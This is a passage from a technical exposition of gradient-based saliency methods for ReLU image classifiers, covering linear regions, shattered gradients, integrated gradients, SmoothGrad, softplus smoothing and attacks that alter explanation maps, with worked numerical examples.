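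For random weights, they prove that the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the length of the segment. A typical unit's pre-activation does not swing up and down many times along the line, so it passes through zero only a few times. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of kinks, and the number of regions does not multiply with each layer.

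Hanin and Rolnick checked this on small fully connected networks trained on MNIST for 20 epochs. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions started close to the number of units, dipped early in training, then recovered. The average distance to the nearest kink stayed between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network with 192 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average can't replace measuring the distance at the input one wants to explain.

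Longer training may reduce the density of kinks near the data. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity as the average density of kinks around the data when small random noise shifts the biases. To a good approximation, it is the sum, over units that can affect the output, of ‖g‖ times the probability density of the unit's pre-activation at zero under this noise. A unit therefore contributes more if its pre-activation is close to zero or changes quickly with the input, the same two conditions that make |z| / ‖g‖ small. At (0.8, 0.6), with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the difference unit contributes about 400 times as much as the sum unit.

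Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, its local complexity dropped and it became harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the input. This is consistent with the nearly constant counts in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, because the drop occurs in the last phase of long training runs. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also tended to lower local complexity. Patel and Montúfar prove bounds that make the drop plausible, but how local complexity develops during training remains an open problem.

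The number or density of kinks doesn't measure how much the gradient changes at each one. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) raises this doubt about density as a measure of complexity, and notes that earlier experiments covered only small networks. A network could have thousands of kinks near an image and almost the same gradient on both sides of each. The relevant measure for an explanation is how similar the gradients at two inputs are.

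### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) calculate this similarity for networks with random starting weights. They begin with networks with a single input and 200 units per layer, and plot the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values of that input. With one hidden layer, the gradient follows a random walk. As the input increases, units switch on one after another, and each adds its own weight to the gradient, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients. With 24 layers, the plot looks like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered.

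The gradient is the sum of the weight products along active routes, those whose units are all on. The explanation therefore depends on counting these routes, here in a plain network with L layers of N units and random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU.

1. The products for two different routes are uncorrelated, because the weights are independent with mean 0. Each product has variance (2/N)^L.
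2. For a given input, about half the units in each layer are on, so (N/2)^L routes are active. The variance of the gradient is (N/2)^L × (2/N)^L = 1.
3. Only routes that are active for both inputs contribute to the covariance between two gradients. If the two inputs switch units on independently, a quarter of each layer is on for both, which leaves (N/4)^L routes.
4. The covariance is therefore (N/4)^L × (2/N)^L = 1/2^L. Because both variances are 1, this is also the correlation.

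Each extra layer halves the correlation between the gradients at two inputs, because half of the units that are on for one input are off for the other. With 10 layers, the correlation is down to about 0.001.

A residual network adds each layer's result to that layer's input, so a route can either pass through the layer or skip it, and the skip is open for every input. Each layer multiplies the variance by 1 + 1 and the covariance by 1 + 1/2, where the first term in each sum comes from the skip. After L layers the correlation is (3/4)^L, which still falls exponentially.

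Batch normalisation slows the decline much more. The skip connection carries the accumulated results of all earlier layers, while normalisation rescales the input to each new layer, so layer l adds only about 1/l of the variance already accumulated. The factors become 1 + 1/l for the variance and 1 + 1/(2l) for the covariance. Over L layers, their products grow in proportion to L and √L, so the correlation falls only as 1/√L. Shrinking each layer's contribution before adding it brings the network even closer to linear and keeps the gradients more alike.

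The table gives the resulting correlations between the gradients at two typical inputs.

| Layers | Plain | Residual | Residual, batch normalisation | The same, layer contributions scaled by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 | 0.71 |

These values assume that a quarter of each layer is on for both inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues find that this holds on average with batch normalisation. Without it, units deep in a plain network tend to be on for almost every input or for almost none, so two inputs share more routes. Two nearly identical images also share more routes. If a fraction p of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, the same counting gives a correlation of p^L in a plain network with L layers. With 50 layers, the correlation is 0.61 for p = 0.99 but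 0.005 for p = 0.9, so the gradients are almost unrelated when a tenth of the units that are on for one input are off for the other.

The analysis applies only to networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but leave open how shattering and training affect each other. Hanin and Rolnick's nearly constant counts don't settle whether shattering decreases, since training could make neighbouring gradients more alike without removing any kinks. Experiments that perturb the inputs of trained networks give more direct evidence of how stable their gradients are.

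The term "shattered gradients" has a second meaning in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a wrong prediction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term for defences that make the gradient nonexistent or incorrect, for example by adding a step that has no derivative, so that an attacker who relies on the gradient gets no useful direction. The gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues study are correct at each input but change rapidly between inputs.

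### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how much small changes to an image alter its saliency map. They used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a trained image classifier, labelled correctly. In one test, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the label did not change. This held for the plain gradient, for integrated gradients and for DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those at a reference input. But the noise mostly rearranged the details of the maps and did not greatly change their overall shape. It is therefore less of a problem for someone who wants to know which part of the photograph matters than for someone who reads individual pixels.

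Deliberate changes of the same size altered the map much more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for changes that altered the map but kept the label. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck. The search relies on how the map changes with the input, but the map is constant within a linear region of a ReLU network. They therefore ran the search on a copy of the network that used softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU. The images they found also changed the maps of the original network.

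Ghorbani and colleagues attribute much of this fragility to the large number of inputs, and the distance formula shows why. Suppose a unit's gradient has length 1 and spreads evenly over 150,000 pixel values. If an attacker changes every value by ε and chooses the signs so that the contributions add up, the pre-activation moves by ε × √150,000, or about 390ε. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the pre-activation typically moves by about ε. An attacker can therefore switch units that random noise of the same size would not.

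They do not conclude that the saliency method is broken, because the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and the two sensitivities differ. Gibaru and Nyiri's experiment with tiny noise on VGG-16 can be interpreted the same way.

Explanation methods that use no gradients are also unstable, so kinks in the network cannot fully account for unstable maps. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) adds Gaussian noise to handwritten digits. The predicted probability barely changes, but all the explanations it tests vary considerably. Some of the largest changes occur with two gradient-free methods, occlusion and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input.

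### Maps that differ between training runs

Retraining a network can also change its saliency map for the same image. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, each from different random starting weights. The copies had similar accuracy (87% to 89%), but their gradients for the same photograph often highlighted different areas. For a photograph of a golf ball, the area one network highlighted hardly overlapped with the area highlighted in the average map.

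Woerl and colleagues measure how well the maps of different networks agree by dividing the size of the average map by the size of the standard deviation across networks. For plain gradients, this ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across two datasets and three architectures, so the variation was about twice as large as the part the networks shared. Thirty unrelated maps would give a ratio of about 0.18. The measured ratios imply a cosine similarity of roughly 0.2 between two networks' maps, where 1 means the maps are proportional and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the methods they tested, only GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from gradients at a late layer, had a ratio above 1.

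Random choices during training, as well as random starting weights, make the maps differ. When all the networks started from the same weights and differed only in those training choices, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the maps still highlighted different places.

In smaller networks that classified images of clothing, adding layers lowered the agreement and widening the layers raised it. Adding ReLU or max pooling to a purely linear network lowered it sharply, which fits the idea that kinks make gradients unreliable. However, VGG19 networks with softplus instead of ReLU had no higher agreement than ResNet18 networks with ReLU (0.585 against 0.589). The comparison is imperfect because the architectures differ and VGG19's max pooling still creates kinks, but it suggests that curvature can have much the same effect as kinks, and so replacing ReLU before training does not solve the problem.

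Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the map is for. Each map correctly describes its own network, so someone explaining a decision by one classifier should use that classifier's gradient. For a pathologist who trains a classifier to learn which tissue features predict a tumour's growth, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many networks, because much of a single map reflects randomness in training. The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 reduces it by a factor of about 5.5. The average can still be misleading if all the networks share a flaw, for example because of their architecture.

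### Irrelevant features that pass the ReLU gates

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, doubt that discontinuous gradients are the main source of noise. They argue that the noise arises because the network fails to filter out irrelevant features. A patch of background can produce positive pre-activations, which pass through the ReLUs to later layers. The gradient then flows back along the same paths and gives the background a score.

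Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random noise. The corner then held no information about the class, and the trained network was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps still gave the corner nonzero scores. In a second experiment, they blocked activations inside a network in areas that corresponded to either the object or the background. Blocking the object's activations affected the class score more, but the background appeared to activate units about as often as the object did. They made this last comparison only by eye.

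They call the scores on the random corner untruthful, but a nonzero derivative there means that the output responds to the corner, even though the corner is useless for the task. The experiment therefore shows that a map can be a poor guide to which features are informative, but it does not show that the map is wrong about how the network behaves.

Unfiltered features and kinks can both contribute to the noise. Unfiltered features give the background nonzero scores, even at an input far from any kink, while kinks make the scores change between two almost identical images.

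Kim and colleagues' remedy, RectGrad, changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through every unit that is on, while RectGrad lets it through only where the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. They often set the threshold so high that only the top 2% of units pass. The maps look much cleaner, but they no longer contain derivatives of the network's output. At (0.8, 0.6), activation times gradient is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the sum unit and 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 for the difference unit. Even a threshold of zero removes the difference unit and changes the gradient from (1, 3) to (2, 2). Going by the modified gradient, adding 0.01 to x2 should raise the output by 0.02, but the output actually rises by 0.03. RectGrad then multiplies the modified gradient by the input, which gives scores of 1.6 for x1 and 1.2 for x2. This reverses the ranking from gradient×input,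 which puts x2 above x1.

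## Averaging gradients along a path from a baseline

At (0.2, 0.3), both units of the small network are off, so the gradient is (0, 0), but raising x2 to 0.9 turns the sum unit on and raises the output from 0 to 0.2. No gradient flows back through a ReLU unit that is off, even if the unit would strongly affect the output once on. The gradient is also zero where a function has levelled out, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has at x = 2 in the earlier example.

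Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this as a basic defect of gradients. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a chosen baseline, such as a black image, to the input. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

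### Why the scores add up to the change in output

Write x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The score of feature i is

(x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1)

The feature scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. To prove it for a ReLU network, let h(α) be the network's output at x′ + α(x − x′).

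1. Between kinks, the chain rule gives the slope of h as the sum over features of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i. Adding up the scores therefore gives the integral of this slope from α = 0 to α = 1.
2. The path crosses finitely many linear regions, so h consists of finitely many straight pieces. Over each piece, the integral of the slope is the value of h at the end minus its value at the start.
3. Because h is continuous, each piece starts at the value where the previous one ended. The intermediate values cancel, leaving h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

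Kinks do no harm to the sum, whatever derivative the software returns there, because the path normally crosses each one at a single point.

A path can also run along a kink for its whole length. On the line from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.6), the difference unit always receives 0. Integrating the computed gradients gives scores of (0.2, 0.2) if the software uses 0 as the derivative of ReLU at zero, and (−0.4, 0.8) if it uses 1. Both pairs sum to 0.4, the correct change in output, but they divide it differently between the two inputs.

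The proof requires the output to be continuous. In the earlier mixture-of-experts example, the output rises by 5 as z goes from −1 to 1, but integrating the slope gives only 3 because the integral misses the jump of 2 at zero.

### A score that changes sign

The path runs from the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0, to the input (0.8, 0.6). At a fraction α of the way along the path, the sum unit's pre-activation is 1.4α − 1, so the unit turns on at α = 5/7. The difference unit's pre-activation is 0.2α, so it is on for all α > 0.

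| Part of the path | Share | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sum unit turns on | 5/7 | (−1, 1) |
| After it turns on | 2/7 | (1, 3) |

The average gradient is (−3/7, 11/7). Multiplying its components by 0.8 and 0.6 gives scores of about −0.34 for x1 and 0.94 for x2, which sum to the output of 0.6.

Gradient×input gave x1 a score of 0.8, so the sign of its score has changed. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient×input uses the slope at the input, where raising x1 raises the output. Integrated gradients divide up the change in output from the baseline, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) interprets each score as a contribution to part of that change. Along most of the path, increasing x1 pushed the output down through the difference unit.

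Lowering x1 from 0.8 while x2 stays at 0.6 lowers the output, and setting x1 to 0 lowers it by the full 0.6. The negative score is easy to misread as showing the opposite. It does not reflect these changes because the straight path moves both features together and never passes through those inputs.

### Choosing a baseline and a path

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores explain the output itself and not a difference between two outputs. More than one baseline can meet this condition. In the small network, (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give an output of 0. From (0.5, 0.5), both units stay on along the path to (0.8, 0.6), and the scores are (0.3, 0.3). The score for x1 is therefore positive with this baseline, although it is negative with (0, 0).

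They therefore add that the baseline should carry no signal. If the baseline were a photograph of a microscope, altered very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, the resulting map would partly reflect the microscope. For images they suggest a black image, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. The zero vector is not a valid word, but they justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

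With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, as they do under gradient×input. With a white baseline, black pixels can have nonzero scores, but white pixels always score zero.

The path is a further choice. One can change x1 first and then x2, or the reverse, and completeness holds each time.

| Path from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| x1 first, then x2 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
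| x2 first, then x1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The last row is the Shapley value, which comes from cost-sharing theory. It averages over every order in which the features could change. With 10,000 pixels, there are far too many orders to enumerate, and many of the intermediate images would be unlike anything in the training data.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a symmetry argument. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that always ensures this, though averages over several paths can ensure it too. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and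 colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey also point out that proofs of the method's uniqueness fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

The path can also run between two internal activations, which is one way to correct attribution patching.

### Checking the number of steps

Software replaces the integral with the average gradient at m evenly spaced points along the path, ending at the input. With one point and a zero baseline, the result is gradient×input. In the running example, the scores approach their exact values slowly as m grows.

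| Steps | x1 | x2 | Sum (exact: 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −0.32 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 50 | −0.32 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 100 | −0.34 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The error comes from the kink at 5/7. With 10 points, three lie beyond it, so the sum unit is on at 30% of the points but along only 28.6% of the path. With 50 points, it is again on at 30% of them. Each kink can add to the sum an error of up to 1/m times the jump in the output's slope along the path. If a unit turns on and off again between two neighbouring points, the average misses that interval.

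Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the true change in output, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum with the true change and add steps if the difference is too large. By that standard, 50 steps are too few here, because the sum is off by almost 7%.

A correct sum doesn't guarantee correct scores, because errors in different scores can cancel. With the baseline (0, 0.1), for example, the difference unit turns on a third of the way along the path. Placing 1% of the path on the wrong side of that kink shifts x1's score by 0.008 and x2's by 0.005 in the opposite direction, but the sum by only 0.003. It is worth checking that each score, as well as the sum, stays stable when the number of steps doubles. In a small ReLU network, one can avoid the approximation by calculating where each unit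 switches and using one gradient per region, but large networks have too many regions along the path for this to be practical.

### Paths that stay in a flat region

Integrated gradients can also be zero for a feature that matters. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) with input (0, 0) and baseline (−1, −1) in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026). The pre-activation rises from −4 to −2 along the path, so the unit stays off and every gradient is zero. Both features therefore score zero, although raising x1 to 2.1 would turn the unit on and raise the output to 0.1.

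These scores still correctly account for the change from the baseline, because the output is 0 along the whole path. They don't measure the effect of changes in other directions. From the baseline (2, 2), where the output is 2, the unit is on for the first half of the path and each feature scores −1. Pramanik and colleagues add that smooth activations such as GELU have a similar problem, since their slopes are close to zero for strongly negative pre-activations.

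HETA, a method for language models, scores a word by adding two terms and multiplying the sum by a measure of how attention carries information from that word. The first term measures the curvature of the output with respect to the word's embedding, and the second measures how much the prediction changes when the word is masked. The curvature term would not help in the HETA paper's ReLU example, because the function is flat around (0, 0), so its gradient and curvature are both zero there. Masking would reveal the effect only if the replacement value were large enough to turn the unit on.

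### Entropy-regularised weights

Averaging along a path smooths out some of the variation between neighbouring gradients, but the resulting maps still change a great deal when the image changes slightly. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, limit how strongly each gradient can influence the scores. At each step along the path, their method (ERIG) takes the change in output over that step and divides it among the features. Feature i, with partial derivative g_i, receives the share

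exp(g_i²/τ) / (sum of exp(g_j²/τ) over all features j)

The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. Lowering τ moves them from almost equal to almost entirely concentrated on the feature with the steepest gradient. Myana and colleagues settled on τ = 3. The shares always sum to 1, so the scores still add up to the change in output.

The drawback is that a feature with no effect no longer scores zero. For example, the function f(x1, x2) = x1 does not depend on x2. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients give scores of (1, 0), but ERIG with τ = 3 gives (0.58, 0.42), because a zero gradient still has a share of exp(0) = 1 before scaling. The shares also do not depend on a gradient's sign, though an appendix to the paper discusses a signed version.

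Myana and colleagues measured stability on 100 ImageNet photographs by adding random noise to each 50 times and recording the largest change in the map. They also measured fidelity by revealing or removing pixels in order of their scores and tracking the classifier's confidence. The table gives results for ResNet101, a ReLU network, and includes IDGI, an earlier method that makes each share proportional to g_i².

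| | Integrated gradients | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the map (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.00009 |
| Largest relative change (lower is better) | 30.3 | 18.7 | 1.07 |
| Confidence as pixels are revealed (higher is better) | 0.395 | 0.492 | 0.489 |
| Confidence as pixels are removed (lower is better) | 0.388 | 0.321 | 0.327 |

In the first row, ERIG appears about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients, but that measure depends on the scale of the map, and ERIG spreads the change in output thinly over all the pixels. The second row divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image, and by that measure ERIG is about 28 times as stable. Even this measure would favour a useless map that gave every pixel the same score, because its scores would change only when their total did. The fidelity rows guard against that, although they depend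 only on how the pixels rank. ERIG does no better than IDGI on them, so on this network it makes the maps more stable but not more faithful.

The choice of baseline can still matter. When Myana and colleagues replaced the black baseline with random noise, the overlap between ERIG's map and the object in the photograph fell by three quarters for EVA-02, a vision transformer, but hardly changed for ResNet101.

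Myana and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the map can change when the input does. The part of the bound that comes from changes in the shares is proportional to 1/τ. The proof assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps. They therefore apply the bound to a smoothed network, whose output is the original network's output averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

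As σ shrinks, the bound grows like 1/σ, so it gives no finite guarantee for the ReLU network itself. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's smoothing argument has the same weakness. The ratio of the part of the bound that comes from the shares to the rest tends to L²/τ, where L is the maximum length of the gradient. This supports the claim that raising τ reduces that part, but the evidence that ERIG is stable on ReLU networks comes from the experiments.

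### What the scores cannot guarantee

People often use integrated gradients to predict what would happen if a feature changed, for instance whether a higher income would help a loan application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that the scores cannot guarantee a correct answer. The theorems cover every method that satisfies completeness and a linearity condition, which requires that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value, satisfy both conditions.

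The theorems also assume that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. They also assume that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

A single feature is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the input is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know what happens between 0.7 and 0.9. Functions A and B are linear between the values in the table.

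| x | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With only one feature, by completeness, the score must equal f(0.8) − f(0), which is 1 for both functions. Yet increasing x from 0.8 raises A and lowers B. Changing A's value at 0 from 0 to 5 changes its score from 1 to −4 but doesn't affect its behaviour between 0.7 and 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near the input is compatible with any score.

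So no test based only on the scores can reliably tell two such behaviours apart. For any such test that classifies models as type A or type B, the worst-case chance of recognising type A plus the worst-case chance of recognising type B is at most 1, which tossing a coin achieves. A positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero score does not guarantee that the feature has no effect.

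This result covers the worst case over all functions in the class, so the scores may still be informative for the networks that training produces. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect and the output's sensitivity to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The gradient's failure on images is not surprising, because a tenth of a pixel's range is far more than the typical distance to the nearest kink in the MNIST classifiers described earlier.

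The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when the change is small enough. Where the gradient exists, it correctly separates features that have an effect from those that do not, whereas integrated gradients still depend on how the function behaves at the distant baseline.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau's result that such methods stay close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline is consistent with this, because it allows for a remainder that grows with curvature, and the counterexamples bend sharply between the baseline and the input. If the same units are on at both ends of the path, there is no bend, so dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its exact gradient. One forward pass at the baseline is enough to check whether the same units are on, though they rarely will be when the baseline is a black image.

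*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. The proof is formalised in Lean, a proof-checking language. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies even when only one network is being explained.

To answer questions about a particular change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on changed inputs. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can change no faster than the input. Suppose a user wants to detect whether changes of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five randomly chosen values. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, reaching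 a chance of about 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

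## Smoothing the gradient or the network

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced *SmoothGrad* because plain saliency maps look grainy, with high scores on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a human viewer. The method adds random noise to an image many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the gradients. Unlike integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path to a distant baseline, SmoothGrad needs no baseline. Its maps look much cleaner than plain saliency maps, but researchers disagree about whether they also describe the network better.

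### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred network

Let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, and let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over all such noise. This function is a blurred version of the network. A small step in x moves every noisy copy by the same step, so the change in the average output is the average of the changes at the copies:

gradient of f_σ at x = average of the gradients of f at x + ε

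SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so apart from sampling error it gives the exact gradient of the blurred network.

In a network with one hidden layer, a unit contributes its weights to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off, so averaging over the noise multiplies its contribution by the probability that it is on. If the unit has pre-activation z and weights w, the noise shifts z by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so this probability is Φ(z / (σ‖w‖)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

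At (0.8, 0.6) with σ = 0.2, both pre-activations have noise of 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28. The sum unit is on with probability Φ(0.4/0.28) = 0.921 and the difference unit with probability Φ(0.2/0.28) = 0.760. The gradient is therefore

2 × 0.921 × (1, 1) − 0.760 × (1, −1) = (1.08, 2.60)

| Noise σ | Sum unit on | Difference unit on | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | (1, 3) |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 92.1% | (1.07, 2.92) |
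| 0.2 | 92.1% | 76.0% | (1.08, 2.60) |
| 0.5 | 71.4% | 61.1% | (0.82, 2.04) |
| 1 | 61.1% | 55.6% | (0.67, 1.78) |

With very large noise, each unit is on half the time wherever the input lies, and the result approaches (0.5, 1.5).

The smoothed gradient, (1.08, 2.60), is slightly wrong about tiny changes. Adding 0.01 to x2 raises the output by 0.03, but the smoothed gradient predicts 0.026. For large changes, it is sometimes more accurate than the plain gradient and sometimes less. Setting x2 to 0 lowers the output by 1.4, and the smoothed gradient's prediction of 1.56 is closer than the plain gradient's 1.8. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.6, and the smoothed gradient's prediction of 0.87 is further off than the plain gradient's 0.8.

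In a deeper network, the gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, and SmoothGrad weights each path by the probability that all its units are active under the added noise.

Averaging makes the largest difference where the slope changes quickly. For example, let f(x) be x plus a zigzag that alternately rises and falls by 0.1 over intervals of 0.01. The slope of f alternates between 11 and −9, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 returns almost exactly 1, the slope of the underlying trend.

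If the map is to show absolute values, one should take them only after averaging the signed gradients. Averaging the absolute slopes of the zigzag instead gives 10, which is the slope of neither the function nor its blurred version. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs, possibly because the sign of the gradient depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background has the opposite gradient to a bright ball on a dark one.

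The identity also requires a continuous output. In the mixture-of-experts example, the slopes on the two sides of z = 0 are 2 and 1, so SmoothGrad averages them to 1.5 there. But blurring the function with σ = 0.2 turns its jump of 2 into a steep ramp, and the slope at z = 0 becomes about 5.5. SmoothGrad misses jumps in TopK autoencoders for the same reason.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

One can also smooth the units themselves. Softplus is the function ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which bends gradually where ReLU has its kink and approaches ReLU as β grows. Its derivative is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With β = 5, the sum unit's derivative at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.881 and the difference unit's is 0.731, so the gradient is

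2 × 0.881 × (1, 1) − 0.731 × (1, −1) = (1.03, 2.49)

This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs a pass for every noisy copy.

The two results are close because, for a single unit, the softplus gradient equals SmoothGrad with noise from a bell-shaped, nearly Gaussian distribution. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. In the running example, β = 5 corresponds to σ of about 0.25, and SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of that size gives (1.03, 2.46). A given β corresponds to less input noise in a unit with larger weights, because β sets the width of the softplus bend in units of the pre-activation.

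The equality fails in deeper networks. Suppose two units on a route always switch together and are on for half the noisy copies. SmoothGrad weights the route by 0.5, but softplus weights it by 0.25, the product of two sigmoids of 0.5. Dombrowski and colleagues still found that the two methods give similar-looking maps in deep networks. Softplus also does not remove the kinks in max pooling. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) removes them by replacing the maximum with LogSumExp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

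A user can replace ReLU with softplus in a copy of a trained network and use the copy only to compute the map. The map then describes the copy, not the original network, which still makes the predictions. At (0.8, 0.6), the ReLU network outputs 0.6, while the softplus copy outputs 0.588 with β = 5 and 1.03 with β = 1. A developer can instead train the network with softplus from the start. Its plain gradient then describes the deployed network exactly, but this does not help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

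### An attack that chooses the map

Ghorbani and colleagues had shown that hardly visible changes to an image can move the focus of its saliency map. Dombrowski and colleagues picked the entire map in advance. Given an image x and a target map t, they search for an altered image x′ that makes

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

as small as possible, where h is the explanation method, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second holds the output still. The search uses gradient descent and resets any pixel that leaves the valid range. Like Ghorbani and colleagues, they run it on a softplus copy of the network and then test the altered image on the original.

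In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat. In another, the target map was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated. They tested the attack on VGG-16, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, gradient×input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps closely resembled their targets, and the images still looked like the originals. The network's predicted label stayed the same for every image, and the median change in its output was about 0.001. The attack worked about as well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

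Their explanation is geometric. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient's direction changes sharply between nearby points on the surface, the surface must bend sharply between them. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

The running example shows such a bend. The inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.62, 0.68) both give an output of 0.6, but they lie on opposite sides of the line x1 = x2, so their gradients are (1, 3) and (2, 2). As a result, x2 ranks far above x1 in the first map and equal to it in the second. The two gradients differ in direction by 27 degrees. With softplus units and β = 5, the gradients are (1.03, 2.49) and (1.21, 2.06), which differ by only 8 degrees.

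For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

β × C × (distance between the inputs along the surface)

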